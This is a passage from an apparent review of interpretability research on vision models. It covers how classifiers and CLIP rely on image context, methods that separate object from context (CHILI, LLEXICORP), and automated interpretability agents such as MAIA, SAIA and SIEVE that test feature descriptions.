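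However, people use context all the time, and it helps them most when an object is small, blurred or partly hidden. Cox and colleagues' participants showed a face response to a featureless smudge when it was on a body, and it would be odd to call this a malfunction. Raman and colleagues themselves point out that some of the bird photographs hide the tail. In those photographs, no predictor can get the tail's colour from the tail itself, so a model trained to answer anyway has to learn to use the chest.

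Part of the disagreement is about what the model is for. Three invented predictors for "white tail" illustrate this. The tail is visible in 80 per cent of photographs. Looking at the tail gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time when it is visible, and guessing is right half the time when it is hidden. Chest colour matches tail colour in 90 per cent of familiar birds, but in only 30 per cent of birds in a new region.

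| Predictor | Accuracy on familiar birds | Accuracy in the new region |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the tail | 86% | 86% |
| Uses the tail, or the chest if the tail is hidden | 94% | 82% |
| Uses only the chest | 90% | 30% |

Context improves accuracy on familiar birds, where even the chest-only predictor beats the tail-only one. In a new region, the tail-only predictor is safest, although the one that uses the chest as a fallback is only slightly worse. If the aim is a truthful label, the chest-only predictor should not be called "white tail", however accurate it is. The fallback predictor could keep the name if it came with an explanation, such as "probably has a white tail, judging by the chest if necessary". Reporting whether the model had detected the tail would be better still.

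This also explains why similar findings can call for different responses. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used an automated system called SAIA and found that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Teachers don't look different from other adults, so a classroom is about the best evidence a photograph can contain. But a pedestrian is visible without a crosswalk, and a car that detects people less reliably elsewhere on the road is dangerous. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues leave such judgments to the model's users.

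### Separating object from context in CLIP

Many recent CBMs get their concepts from CLIP's similarity scores, which saves the work of labelling. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether these scores show that a concept is present. They compared three sets of photographs: one class with the concept visible, the same class without it, and another class that lacks it.

| Average CLIP score | Concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
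|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is how often the set without the concept scored higher than the set with it, so 0.50 is chance level. CLIP's score for "tail" mostly reflects whether the picture shows the kind of animal that has a tail. The comparison is imperfect because photographs that leave out a part are more often close-ups, which may raise the score.

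Their remedy, CHILI, splits the score into an object part and a context part. It first writes the score for image I and text T as a sum over image patches i, layers l and attention heads h:

S(I, T) = Σ A_{i,l,h} + ε

Each term is the amount one head passes directly from one patch to the class token, measured along the direction of the text. The remainder ε is everything else. CHILI then smooths each head's map with a median filter to remove isolated spikes from outlier tokens. It gives each head a weight w between 0 and 1, using images in which concepts are outlined. The weight is higher if the head's map tends to overlap with the outlines. The object part is w times the smoothed map, and the context part is (1 − w) times the same map.

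CHILI sorts heads rather than regions, so a head with a high weight still contributes its background patches to the object part. A patch on the object may also carry information that earlier layers brought in from elsewhere. Kazmierczak and colleagues say their method neglects this indirect effect.

The score for detecting whether the concept is visible, where 0.5 is chance, rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.587 for monuments, from 0.495 to 0.596 for ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 for birds. The accuracy of CBMs built on the object part fell by 0.33, 0.75 and 0.15 percentage points respectively. The object part still barely detects the concepts, so it probably still contains plenty of context, and the small drop in accuracy may not show that CBMs can do without context.

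### Labels that mark co-occurrence

Instead of removing context, one can label it. LLEXICORP has a language model look at the images that most activate a CNN channel and name what they share. The language model then compares this name with the region where the channel is active in a new image, and picks one of four relations:

1. *Direct recognition*: the region shows the named concept.
2. *Feature recognition*: the region shares visual cues with it.
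3. *Co-occurrence*: the concept is absent, but it often appears alongside what the region shows.
4. *Misidentification*: none of these applies.

In a photograph of a cheeseburger, a channel named "wooden cylindrical objects" was active on the French fries, so LLEXICORP labelled this "feature recognition". Its instructions call for the label "co-occurrence" if a "sand" channel is active on a camel standing on grass. A second set of labels describes how the concept relates to the predicted class, for instance as a part of the object or as its usual surroundings.

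These distinctions are useful because "sand" alone would badly misdescribe the camel case. But the language model assigns them from heatmaps and general knowledge, without changing the image. It can use the fact that camels live in deserts whether or not the CNN has learned this. The channel might only respond to a sandy colour, in which case a sand-coloured sofa on the same grass would activate it too. In another example, a channel is active on the leaves around a lizard, and the language model describes the leaves as the lizard's habitat. Kůr and colleagues did not test whether the channel would still be active on those leaves without the lizard.

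### Systems that run their own experiments

Testing every label by hand would take too long, so researchers have begun to automate the experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a vision-language model that writes small programs to investigate a unit. It can find the images that activate the unit most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. In an example from MIT's account of the project, MAIA's hypotheses were that a neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the response. MAIA can also put the same object in different contexts, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child.

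To evaluate a description, Rott Shaham and colleagues had a language model write prompts for images that should activate the unit and for neutral images, then generated the images and measured the activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's, and often about as well as those of human experts. The neutral images showed unrelated things, such as a red bus. If a unit responds to any bow tie, the description "a bow tie on a dog" will still produce images that activate it, and the red bus won't. So the test penalises descriptions that are too broad, but not ones that include unnecessary context.

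SAIA tests its conclusions with harder comparisons. It generates about ten images of the target with the suspected attribute and about as many of the same target without it. If the model's scores don't separate the two sets, SAIA revises the conclusion and tests again. In one case, its first hypothesis was that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings, but it then found that the high scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear.

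Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models into which they had built dependencies, and on ten more with two dependencies each. Five of the ten required both attributes, and SAIA found both in four of them, while a system like MAIA never did. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. Such models are harder for people to diagnose too, because an investigator who has found one sufficient cause tends to stop looking.

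Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check names in a simpler way with a system called SIEVE. It crops a unit's top images to the hotspot, groups similar crops and uses CLIP to propose names. It then generates images from each name and measures how often they strongly activate the unit. For one unit in a ResNet-18, images generated from "curly dense coat" did so 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a name about small round whiskers, although both names came from images that activated the unit strongly. Across a layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's names averaged 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier method. Some of that lead may come from SIEVE discarding names that fail the same kind of test.

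SIEVE's check can miss a unit's dependence on context. The crops remove most of the surroundings, but an image generator prompted with "curly dense coat" may well produce a whole dog in a garden. If the unit responds only when the dog's face appears with its coat, the name will still pass. Cropping the generated images, or prompting for the same coat on a sheep and on a rug, would help to detect this dependence.

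These systems have other weaknesses. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. SAIA did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations, probably because the language model behind it shares those associations. MAIA used GPT-4V and SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer language models may well do better. But the instructions would still be a problem. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA-style agent 25 rounds of experiments on each SAE feature in a bottleneck model, then asks it for a "specific visual concept" and a short label. The agent might discover that the surroundings matter, but that format doesn't require it to report this.

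### From the feature to the model's answer

A feature helps to explain a model's answer only if it also affects that answer. Stevens and colleagues tested this by editing features. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the model's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a "sand" feature at all patches in a DINOv2 model that labels every region of an image. The model relabelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture stayed the same.

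These are individual examples chosen through an interactive display, so they don't show how often such edits work. Edits inside the model also don't show what in the image activated the features.

Combining image edits with feature edits can show which features carry the effect of an image change to the model's answer. Suppose a classifier's score for "deer" is 8 for a deer in a forest and 5 for the same deer pasted into an office, and that one feature on the deer falls from 10 to 2. The background has affected both the feature and the score, but the drop in the feature may not have caused the drop in the score. Running the office image again with the feature set back to 10 tests this. If the score rises to 7, restoring the feature has recovered two of the three lost points, and it is fair to say that the model relies on the forest partly through this feature. A control should restore a different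 feature by a similar amount, since any large edit might raise the score.
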